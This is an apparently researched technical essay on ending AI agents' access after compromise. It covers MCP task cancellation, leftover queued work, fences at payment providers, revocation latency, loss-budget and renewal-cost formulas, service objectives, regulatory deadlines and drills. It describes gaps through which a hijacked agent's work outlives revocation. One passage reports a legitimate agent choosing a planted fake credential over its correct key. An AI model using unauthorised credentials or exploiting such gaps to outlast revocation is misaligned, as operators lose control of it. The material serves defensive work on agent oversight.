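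A successful reply to a cancellation request does not always mean the work has stopped. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has a draft extension for long-running tasks. Under MCP's *Tasks*, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still be listed as working, and it may end as completed instead of cancelled.

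The rule makes sense, because a server can't promise to stop work that it has already passed to another company or that is almost finished. But the extension also lets the agent's software delete its record of a task as soon as it sends the request. Operators investigating an attack should keep that record, because they need the task's identifier to find out how the task ended.

Zhu and Wang compare what an operator can conclude from different signals:

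| Signal | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| A server acknowledges a cancellation | The task, or others that it started, may continue |
| The agent's process exits | Remote jobs, timers and other credentials may remain active |
| The issuer revokes the token | Derived credentials may work, and accepted requests may take effect |
| One provider has no work left under the old permission | A message may still be travelling to or from another provider |

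### A worker that serves two agents

The problem is harder when other agents also need the program that holds the leftover work. Zhu and Wang give the example of a remote worker that acts on permissions from two independent sources, A and B. In the retailer's case, A could be the refund agent and B the billing agent, with the worker sending both agents' payments to a payment provider.

The refund agent, under an attacker's control, reserves $400 with the provider and queues an instruction for the worker to pay it out. After the operator cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and confirms that its process has exited, the worker can still pick up the instruction and complete the payment.

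Shutting down the worker would stop the attacker's payment, but it would also stop billing. Leaving the worker running would let the payment through, perhaps under the worker's own identity, which is still valid. *VERA* offers a way to decide whether a shared agent should keep its authority, but here the worker should keep its authority and the $400 payment should be blocked.

Zhu and Wang solve this by recording which permission each job relies on. Once the operator withdraws the refund agent's permission, a job that relied on it can continue only if another current permission is sufficient by itself. The system has to make a new decision under that permission and switch the job to it in one indivisible step, without changing what the job does. The billing agent has no permission to issue refunds, so the $400 payment fails this test. A job to update a customer's address might pass if both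 agents were allowed to make that change.

Some jobs need permission from both sources. If a large refund requires approval from both the refund agent and the billing agent, withdrawing either approval stops it.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) takes a simpler approach, in which revoking a permission also revokes every permission derived from it. If a worker wakes up after the operator has cancelled the main task, its permission no longer works. This approach is easier to check and suits jobs with only one source of authority. But it has no step for moving a legitimate job to another source, so the operator would have to authorize that job again.

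### Fences at the point of effect

The payment provider is the last place where the $400 payment can still be blocked. Zhu and Wang call this kind of block a fence. Once it is in place, the provider refuses any action that relies on the withdrawn permission, even if the request was sent before the revocation.

Their six-step procedure comes down to four main tasks:

1. The issuer retires the current version of the permission, so that nobody can obtain new authority under it.
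2. Each service that can carry out an effect installs its own fence against the retired version.
3. The services account for all remaining work under that version. Each item has to end, expire, meet a fence or move to another valid permission, unless a service accepted it before its fence was in place.
4. A separate program checks that the accounts are complete and agree with each other.

After the issuer retires the permission, a service may still accept some actions until it installs its fence. Each service checks whether an action comes before or after the fence in its own log, so different companies' clocks don't have to agree. The service issues a receipt for each action it accepted before the fence and refuses any that comes after.

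Two services can both have empty queues while a message is travelling between them, so their accounts have to be matched. Every message therefore needs a unique identifier, and the sender's record of it has to match exactly one outcome at the receiving end. Counting messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that leftover work can cause the same problem in widely used software. In the experiments, Santos-Grueiro paused an action after its permission check, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, and then let the action continue.

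In Kubernetes, which manages programs running in containers, deleting a permission stopped new requests, but a paused request still saved its data in all 30 trials. Rechecking the permission just before saving prevented this every time. In the messaging system NATS, the queue's counters had dropped to zero, but a worker that had already taken a message still published its result in all 30 trials.

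In all ten trials, Kafka, which stores streams of messages, reported that it had deleted a permission, and then a server that had not yet applied the change accepted a new message. Waiting for every server to apply the change prevented this, but a message that had already passed its permission check could still get through.

For NATS and Kafka, Santos-Grueiro's remedy was to report success only after earlier work had finished. This makes the report accurate but doesn't prevent that work from taking effect. An operator trying to stop a fraudulent payment needs a fence that rejects it, as the second check in Kubernetes did.

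The full Kafka version reduced throughput by 15% to 19% in a small test deployment. Once the servers had shown that they were up to date, confirmation took a median of 18.6 milliseconds after the deletion finished. After a server restarted, it took about five seconds. These delays are small beside many of those measured elsewhere, but a busy service might find the lost throughput expensive. (Because the experiments forced the unlucky timing, the results show that these gaps exist, not how often ordinary work falls into them.)

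### Agents that have already read the bad output

A fence against one agent's permission does not stop other agents from acting on what that agent told them, because they use their own permissions, which nobody has withdrawn.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a group of agents that controlled household devices. A planning agent produced a faulty schedule, and an assistant that read it began sending wrong commands to a lamp. When an alarm went off 15 seconds after the assistant started work, seven wrong commands had taken effect and 13 more were on the way. Blocking the planner's schedule at that point prevented none of the 13. Blocking commands to all devices prevented them, but also stopped an unrelated agent that was working correctly.

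Emptying the queues would not have helped much, because agents across several test workflows had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions by the time of the alarm. Zhan and colleagues instead record what each agent reads, trace the faulty output forward, and check each pending action again just before it takes effect. This stopped all 13 lamp commands and left the unrelated agent running.

The method depends on the alarm correctly identifying the faulty output and on the order reaching the device in time. The first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alarm. At the busiest site, one control message in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or longer, so an action due within a second or two of the alarm might have happened before the order arrived.

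### Finished, not finished or cannot tell

Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on whether a withdrawn permission can still cause effects:

- Finished: every service has a fence, and the records account for all work and messages under the old permission.
- Not finished: there is evidence of a remaining job, an unmatched message or an action accepted after the fence.
- Cannot tell: there is no known leftover work, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

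If the operator finds a live job, the verdict is "not finished" even when a report from another service is missing, because one live job is enough to show that the revocation is incomplete. Waiting can change "cannot tell" to "finished" only if the remaining permissions have a trustworthy expiry time.

Sometimes the only honest answer is "cannot tell." Suppose an outside provider offers no way to list or block pending jobs. It may have nothing left to do, or it may have a delayed payment that will go out tomorrow. If both cases look the same to the operator, no analysis can distinguish them. The operator then has to get more information from the provider or cut off the provider's ability to cause harm, for instance by closing the account it draws money from.

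Even after a verdict of "finished", agents may still be running under other permissions, and payments made before the fence are not reversed. Recovering that money is a separate task.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases on one machine, and the software gave the expected result in every case. Its fences still worked after a restart, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 records the researchers had falsified. This is good evidence that the logic works as designed, but companies would still have to connect it to real payment systems, queues and login services.

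### What has to be on the list

The guarantee covers only what the operator has registered. According to Zhu and Wang, the register must include every service where the agent's work can run or wait, every route that work can take between services, and every place where it can have a protected effect. The system must also record which permission each job relies on and any others that would be sufficient.

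Besides being registered, a service has to be able to enforce a fence, and every protected action has to pass through such a service. The fences and records have to survive crashes, and any expiry time the operator relies on needs a trustworthy clock. If a registered service can't meet these requirements, the verdict is "cannot tell". If a service is missing from the register, the verdict may be "finished" even though the agent's work continues there.

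The monitoring program that Liu, Yu and Zhang built has the same limitation, since it can't wait for a receipt from a gateway that nobody listed. A fence, however, can stop an agent that is missing from the operator's records. In OpenAI's case, a fence at every service the overlooked workload could reach would have refused its actions, provided that its requests showed which permission they relied on. An operator with limited time should therefore list the places where an agent can do damage before listing every copy of the agent.

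## Comparing the cases and choosing a service level

An operator who knows where an agent can do damage still has to decide how quickly its access must end. The delays in the cases so far range from about four seconds to more than a day. The table below compares them with one more design, a gateway that regularly polls the issuer for revocations. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports on a gateway of this kind that polled every five seconds. It began refusing all requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation, and 5.2 seconds at most.

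| Case | What the operator revokes | How verifiers learn of it | Delay | During a partition | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates in Firefox | Certificate | Lists from CAs, compressed and sent out by Mozilla | Up to about 36 hours after someone reports a stolen key | Firefox keeps using its last list | None for individual browsers |
| Google standard API keys | Key | Deletion spreads between servers | 8 to 23 minutes, measured | Not published | None |
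| AWS access keys | Key | Change spreads between servers | About 4 seconds, measured | Not published | Customer has to test |
| Microsoft's continuous access evaluation | A user's tokens | Entra sends events to services | Up to 5 minutes 20 seconds, measured; Microsoft warns of 15 minutes | A token may last up to 28 hours if its event is lost | None that customers can see |
| Heartbeat credentials | A parent agent and its sub-agents | Heartbeats stop | 40 seconds at most; 39.2 measured | Verifiers refuse requests | Expiry, if keys and clocks are sound |
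| Action limits | Credential | Issuer refuses to renew it | At most n actions; 50 in a simulation | Agent stops when its actions run out | The count, if verifiers keep it |
| Gateway that asks every 5 seconds | Certificate for an action | Gateway asks the issuer | At most 5.2 seconds, measured | Gateway refuses requests once its last answer expires | Refusals at the gateway |
| 16-server experiment | A user's session | Signed notices, passed on by receivers | No later calls took effect normally; half did during a fault | Gateways kept accepting calls | Receipts from every gateway and a check of effects |
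| Incidents of 2025 and 2026 | Tokens, keys and leaked secrets | Mostly not published | Unknown; detection took up to 12 days | Not published | None published |

These delays are not strictly comparable. ERNW measured the time until the first refusal, while Aikido measured the time until the last success. The certificate figure also includes the time a CA may spend investigating, which the other figures leave out.

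### Messages and expiry

In every case with a known mechanism, a verifier stops accepting a credential either because it receives news of the revocation or because something it needs runs out, such as a token's lifetime, a heartbeat or an allotted number of actions. The delay depends more on design than on distance, as Google's keys showed. In most cases the operator also cannot tell from outside when the last verifier has stopped accepting the credential.

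The cases differ most when part of the network fails. A verifier that relies on revocation messages may keep accepting a revoked credential until the message arrives, while one that relies on heartbeats refuses all agents, including valid ones, after 40 seconds without a heartbeat.

An operator therefore needs to know both the usual and the longest possible delay for each system. The usual delay depends mostly on messages, and the longest depends mostly on expiry. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* keeps both within about five seconds because it checks revocation status often and doesn't rely on old results.

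### How much time a loss limit allows

To decide whether a delay is acceptable, the operator can start from the largest loss it is willing to bear. Let L be that loss, r the loss per second while an attacker has access, D the time that detection and decision take, and R the revocation latency. The attacker can cause a loss of r × (D + R). Keeping this within L requires:

R ≤ L / r − D

Suppose the retailer will accept a loss of $5,000, and its refund agent can pay out one $40 refund every two seconds, or $20 a second. The total time available is $5,000 / $20 = 250 seconds. If detection and decision take 120 seconds, 130 remain for revocation.

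| Revocation latency | Total time | Loss | Within $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 124 seconds | $2,480 | Yes |
| 40 seconds | 160 seconds | $3,200 | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 420 seconds | $8,400 | No |
| 23 minutes | 1,500 seconds | $30,000 | No |
| 1 hour | 3,720 seconds | $74,400 | No |

The 40-second heartbeat bound is within the budget. The five-minute token that Subramanian and Sengupta suggest is not, because even its average delay of 150 seconds is too long. Cutting the bound from 40 seconds to four would save the retailer $720 per incident, while halving the time for detection and decision would save $1,200. Once revocation latency is well within the budget, money is probably better spent on alarms than on faster revocation.

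The loss rate in the formula has to be the fastest an attacker could cause, which may be far above the agent's normal rate. If a thief's script could issue 100 refunds a second, the loss would be $4,000 a second and the whole budget would be gone in 1.25 seconds. It is therefore safe to assume one refund every two seconds only if the payment service enforces that limit.

Work already in the queue further reduces the time available. If the queue holds refunds worth Q dollars that nobody can cancel, the formula becomes R ≤ (L − Q) / r − D. With $2,000 in the queue, the retailer has 30 seconds instead of 130, so heartbeats with a 40-second bound are now too slow.

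The same calculation works for losses not measured in money. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that the Salesloft Drift theft affected more than 700 companies in ten days. At an even pace, that is one company about every 20 minutes, so a provider that could tolerate ten affected customers would have had almost three and a half hours to detect the theft, decide to revoke access, and revoke it. The formula does not apply to losses that happen all at once, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, because they have no meaningful rate per second.

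### When detection uses up the budget

If the retailer takes ten minutes to detect the attack and decide what to do, it has lost $12,000 before anyone orders the revocation. The formula gives −350 seconds, so even instant revocation would come too late. The retailer then has to limit what the agent can do before anyone notices a problem.

A spending cap is the most direct way to limit losses. After $5,000 of refunds, the payment service blocks any more until a person has reviewed them. A cap that reset automatically every day would allow losses of up to $60,000 in a 12-day attack.

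The retailer could also slow the agent down. If detection and decision take ten minutes and revocation takes 40 seconds, the loss must stay below $5,000 / 640, or $7.81 a second. Limiting the agent to one $40 refund every six seconds would keep the total loss to about $4,300. The restriction would hardly affect an agent that normally pays 200 refunds a day, except perhaps after a product recall.

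The retailer could instead have a person approve each refund in advance. This protects the money only if reviewers check each one carefully, and it makes customers wait. Requiring approval only for large refunds would reduce the work, but an attacker could then stay below the threshold, so the retailer would still need a cap on the total refunded.

Decoys can sometimes make detection much faster. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers planted a fake credential behind a gateway that immediately revoked any agent that used the credential. Three attacking agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway served them the credential, and nearly all of that time passed before they tried it. The gateway refused their 58 later requests and let other agents continue.

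Three captures are a small sample, and a hijacked refund agent has little reason to look for another credential when its own already lets it issue refunds. In another run, the trap caught a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions but came across the fake one, preferred it and lost its access. An operator who lets software revoke access automatically should therefore have a quick way to restore it. The 120 seconds in the retailer's budget are probably realistic only with such automation, because a person who has to read an alert, understand it and find the right command can easily take longer.

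### What frequent renewal costs

The loss limit gives a maximum delay but doesn't show whether a shorter one is worth the money. For credentials that lapse unless the issuer renews them, the operator can estimate this by adding the cost of processing renewals to the cost of a revoked agent keeping access until its credential lapses. Renewing more often raises the first cost and lowers the second.

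Suppose the retailer has 1,000 agents, a million renewals cost $1, and two incidents a year each cost $20 a second until access ends. Let T be the renewal interval in seconds. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the agents make 1,000 × 31,536,000 / T renewals a year, which cost $31,536 / T.

When the operator orders a revocation, the agent's current credential has anywhere from zero to T seconds left, or T/2 on average. Two incidents therefore cost 2 × $20 × T/2 = $20T a year after the order. The total is:

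C(T) = 31,536 / T + 20T

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 31,536 / T² = 20. This gives T = √1,576.8, or about 39.7 seconds, where the two costs are equal.

| Renewal interval | Renewals per year | Losses after the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $3,154 | $200 | $3,354 |
| 40 seconds | $788 | $800 | $1,588 |
| 5 minutes | $105 | $6,000 | $6,105 |
| 1 hour | $9 | $72,000 | $72,009 |

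In general, with N agents, a cost of c per renewal, k incidents a year and Y seconds in a year, the cheapest interval is T = √(2NcY / kr). The square root reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. An operator who underestimates the number of incidents by a factor of four will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%. Choosing an interval half as long as the best one raises it by the same amount.

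The result matches the 40-second heartbeat bound only by a coincidence of the inputs, some of which are doubtful. The calculation assumes that each incident involves one agent. If an attacker hijacked 100 agents at once through a shared weakness, the loss would be $2,000 a second and the best interval would be four seconds. The calculation also assumes that a revocation order is equally likely to come at any point in the interval. The average delay in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, just over half of the five-second interval, fits that assumption. An operator planning for the worst case would count the full interval as lost, which reduces the best interval to 28 seconds.

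The price of a renewal is the weakest input. A dollar per million might cover the processing, but not the time an agent spends waiting. If each renewal holds the agent up for 80 milliseconds and the agent's time is worth a dollar an hour, the wait costs 22 times as much as the processing, and the cheapest interval rises to about 190 seconds. That is beyond the 130 seconds that the loss limit allows. The limit has to win in such a case, because a low average cost is no help to a retailer that can't afford the worst incident. (Agents can avoid most of the wait by requesting the next credential in the background.)

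Having verifiers poll the issuer for revocations often costs less than having agents renew their credentials. Each response can cover every agent, so the cost depends on the number of verifiers. If the retailer's three verifiers polled the issuer every five seconds, they would make about 19 million requests a year, costing $19. Renewing 1,000 agents' credentials at the same interval would cost about $6,300 a year. An operator with many agents and few gateways should therefore probably choose polling, if it controls the gateways.

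### The effect of issuer outages

Short intervals also make agents lose more work when the issuer is down, because agents stop when their credentials expire and can't be renewed. In a ten-minute outage, a 40-second credential has 20 seconds left on average when the outage begins, so the agent loses 580 seconds of work. The average loss is 450 seconds with a five-minute credential and only 50 with a one-hour credential, because most one-hour credentials don't expire during the outage.

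Suppose each idle agent costs the retailer a cent a second, or $10 a second for all 1,000.

| Renewal interval | Yearly cost without outages | With one ten-minute outage | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | $1,588 | $7,388 | $24,788 |
| 5 minutes | $6,105 | $10,605 | $24,105 |
| 1 hour | $72,009 | $72,509 | $74,009 |

With one outage a year, the best interval rises only from 40 seconds to 46. With four outages a year, a five-minute interval becomes slightly cheaper than a 40-second one, but it still exceeds the loss limit. A retailer with an issuer that unreliable should pay for a second issuer rather than use longer-lived credentials.

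Agents can keep working through brief outages if they renew their credentials well before they expire. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting which agents are running, uses a similar margin. A server marks an agent as unreachable only after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some variation in network delay. If the retailer applied the same ratio, a credential could last 50 seconds and the agent could renew it every 20 seconds. The agent would always have at least 30 seconds left, so a shorter outage would not stop it.

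The margin requires twice as many renewals as a 40-second interval, and a revoked agent keeps its access for 40 seconds on average instead of 20. The yearly cost before outages doubles to about $3,180. That seems reasonable if brief interruptions are common, and the maximum of 50 seconds is still far below 130.

### Objectives by class of action

An operator can turn these figures into a service level objective, a measurable target for the system. For the retailer's refunds, the objective might be that 99% of revocations take effect at every verifier within 40 seconds of staff submitting the order, and all of them within 130 seconds.

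The wording of the service level matters because starting the clock when the issuer records the revocation would hide any delay in the operator's own tools. The clock should stop at the last request that any verifier accepts, rather than at a success message. Leftover work needs its own deadline, such as requiring staff to cancel or block all queued refunds before the next payment run.

Completing 99% of revocations on time is different from having 99% of verifiers refuse a token on time, because a thief needs only one verifier that still accepts it. The objective therefore has to list every verifier, including those run by outside suppliers, and specify who keeps the list current. A revocation should count as finished only when every verifier on that list refuses the token.

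One objective rarely suits everything an agent does. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking what a person or agent may do, sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence, depending among other things on its source and the risk of the transaction. A verifier checks the age when it is about to rely on the evidence, for instance when a payment starts. The retailer could apply the same idea as follows, with figures chosen for illustration:

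| Class of action | 99% of revocations within | Maximum | If a verifier cannot confirm authorization | Full drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public web pages | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Allow until the token expires | Yearly |
| Editing product descriptions | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | Refuse after 10 minutes | Every three months |
| Refunds of up to $40 | 40 seconds | 130 seconds | Refuse after 120 seconds | Monthly |
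| Exporting customer records, deleting backups, changing permissions | Check before every action | Requests already in progress | Refuse immediately | Monthly |

For refunds, messages to the verifiers normally end the agent's access within 40 seconds. The retailer allows up to 130 seconds so that short outages don't block valid agents. A verifier that loses contact keeps accepting them for up to 120 seconds, and the other ten seconds allow for clock errors and requests in progress.

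Checking for revocation before every action is practical for the last class because such actions are rare and a short delay does no harm. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* added 28 milliseconds to an action in Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to one in AWS, mostly for tasks other than the revocation check.

Parakhin also assigns immediate push to financial operations, expiry to bulk updates of customer records, occasional checks to analytics, and action limits to very fast software. Parakhin recommends that no agent making more than about ten calls a second should hold a credential with only a time limit. That threshold doesn't depend on what the calls do, although an agent that reads 50 public pages a second is less dangerous than one that sends a single large payment a day.

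Refusing tool calls whenever authorization is uncertain isn't always the safe choice. Locking out an agent that shuts down overheating equipment could do more harm than letting it act on a stale permission. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* offers options rather than one rule for all systems. For high-impact work, it suggests that an operator could pause new tool calls until the gateways' receipts arrive, send the calls through an immediate check, or end the affected part of the task. In the overheating example, the operator could withdraw every permission except the one to shut equipment down.

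### Published targets

Few published targets are specific enough to copy, and NIST's catalogue of controls appears to set none. Artis (2026) proposes one for AI agents in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, a post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. An operator should be able to revoke a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task or all tokens in a chain of delegation, and the revocation should spread in under 30 seconds. Tokens would last five minutes by default.

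Thirty seconds would fit easily within the retailer's time limit. But Artis gives no measurements, and doesn't state when the clock starts or whether the figure is an average or a maximum. The proposal also lets services verify a chain of delegation offline, so revocation within 30 seconds must depend on some other channel. If that channel fails, the five-minute lifetime becomes the limit, which is too long for the refund agent.

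US rules on staff access are older and slower, but more precise. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the power grid. When someone's employment ends, its standard *CIP-004-7* gives a utility 24 hours to remove their remote access and unescorted access to protected sites. The deadline applies to the most important control systems and to medium-impact ones with outside network connections. When someone transfers, the utility has until the end of the next calendar day after it decides the person no longer needs the access. It has 30 days to revoke certain individual accounts and change shared passwords the person knew.

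The long deadlines are more reasonable than they look. The standard notes that removing someone's ability to get in may be different from deleting all of their access rights. Once a former employee can't reach the system, deleting their old account is less urgent. Hugging Face's team also cut network access before it had replaced every credential. An operator of AI agents can do the same, but only if all of the agent's routes pass through a point the operator controls.

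CIP-004-7 is due to be replaced. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved 11 revised standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), which take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) explains that the new standard extends the rules on remote access to more systems. The new standard also exempts physical access at some remote sites from the 24-hour deadline, because changing the locks there may require a visit. Agent operators face a similar problem with suppliers that can't revoke access quickly, and should document these exceptions rather than set a deadline they know they will miss.

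Health care may get a much shorter deadline. In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed that organizations end a worker's access to patient data within an hour of the job ending. If the worker also had access to another organization's systems, the employer would have to notify that organization within 24 hours. The notification requirement sets no deadline for the other organization to act.

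The proposal is not yet law. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* states that the existing rule stays in force in the meantime, and National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* reports that the department now expects to publish the final version in July 2027.

| Target | Clock starts | Limit | Status | Loss at $20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artis, for AI agents | Not stated | 30 seconds | Proposal | $600 |
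| Honea, for leaked credentials | When someone finds the leak | 60 seconds until "dead, or dying" | Proposal | $1,200 |
| Microsoft's continuous access evaluation | When the event occurs | 15 minutes | Warning, not a guarantee | $18,000 |
| HHS, for health care workers | When the job ends | 1 hour | Proposed rule | $72,000 |
| NERC, for grid workers | When the job ends | 24 hours | In force | $1,728,000 |
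| CA/Browser Forum, for stolen website keys | When the CA obtains evidence | 24 hours until it revokes | In force | $1,728,000 |

The last column applies the refund agent's loss rate to rules written for other purposes, so it shows only that those rules can't be carried over unchanged. A human clerk who pays a $40 refund every two minutes could lose the retailer $1,200 in an hour. The agent works 60 times as fast and could lose the same amount in one minute, so a one-hour rule for people corresponds to about a one-minute rule for this agent.

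Two features of the staff rules are worth copying. First, the deadline for removing access is counted from the end of a person's job, so a manager who forgets to order the removal still misses it. An operator could count the deadline for an agent from the end of its task or from the day its owner leaves the company. Second, NERC asks for evidence beyond a signed form, such as logs showing that the person no longer has access.

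### Drills

A written deadline does not ensure that anyone meets it. *Enforcement Explained*, from ReliabilityFirst, which enforces NERC's standards in part of the United States, reports many failures to meet the 24-hour deadline for revoking access for vendors' staff. A utility may not hear in time that a contractor's employee has left. The rule those utilities broke had the same wording as the current one and allowed a whole day, so an operator who promises 40 seconds should expect to miss some deadlines too.

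The HHS proposal would require organizations to review and test their procedures for ending access at least once a year. For AI agents, that is too seldom to learn much. The retailer could run a drill like this:

1. Staff create a test agent with the same kind of credentials as the refund agent, but restrict its refunds to one cent, paid to an account the retailer owns.
2. The agent sends at least one request a second to every verifier on the list.
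3. At a random time, whoever is on duty revokes the agent's access using the normal procedure.
4. The test agent keeps trying until well after the maximum has passed, and staff record the last request that each verifier accepted.
5. Staff check with the payment provider that no later refund went out, including any that the agent had queued.

The random time in step 3 is important because a drill that always starts on the hour could measure too short or too long a delay if checks also run on the hour. One of Parakhin's simulations shows how timing can affect the result. In it, software detected an agent's strange behaviour and revoked its access automatically. Checks every ten steps let through about 11 unauthorized actions on average, compared with 108 for immediate push, which took ten steps to arrive. The timing favoured periodic checks, because the next check came about two steps after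 the revocation in nearly every run, whereas the wait would average five steps if revocations happened at random times.

Some drills should include a fault. Staff can block the connection to one verifier and confirm that it starts refusing requests at 120 seconds, or give the test agent a sub-agent and check that the sub-agent loses access too. They should also hold a few drills at weekends and without warning, starting from a fake alert instead of an order to revoke access. Only these unannounced drills measure the time spent on detection and decision, which is almost half of the retailer's 250 seconds.

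To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of revocations meet the deadline, the retailer would need 299 successful full drills in a row, which would take about 25 years at one a month. An automatic test that revokes a harmless agent every hour could show this in less than two weeks, if the hourly results are independent and the system doesn't change in the meantime. The retailer would still need a monthly drill with people, because the automatic test doesn't measure how long it takes to reach the right person on a Sunday.

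When a drill misses the deadline, the retailer can slow refunds the same day, without waiting for an engineer to fix the delay. For example, if revocation takes 200 seconds, detection, decision and revocation together take 320 seconds, and the retailer could lose $6,400. Slowing refunds to one every three seconds would reduce that to about $4,300, which is within the limit.
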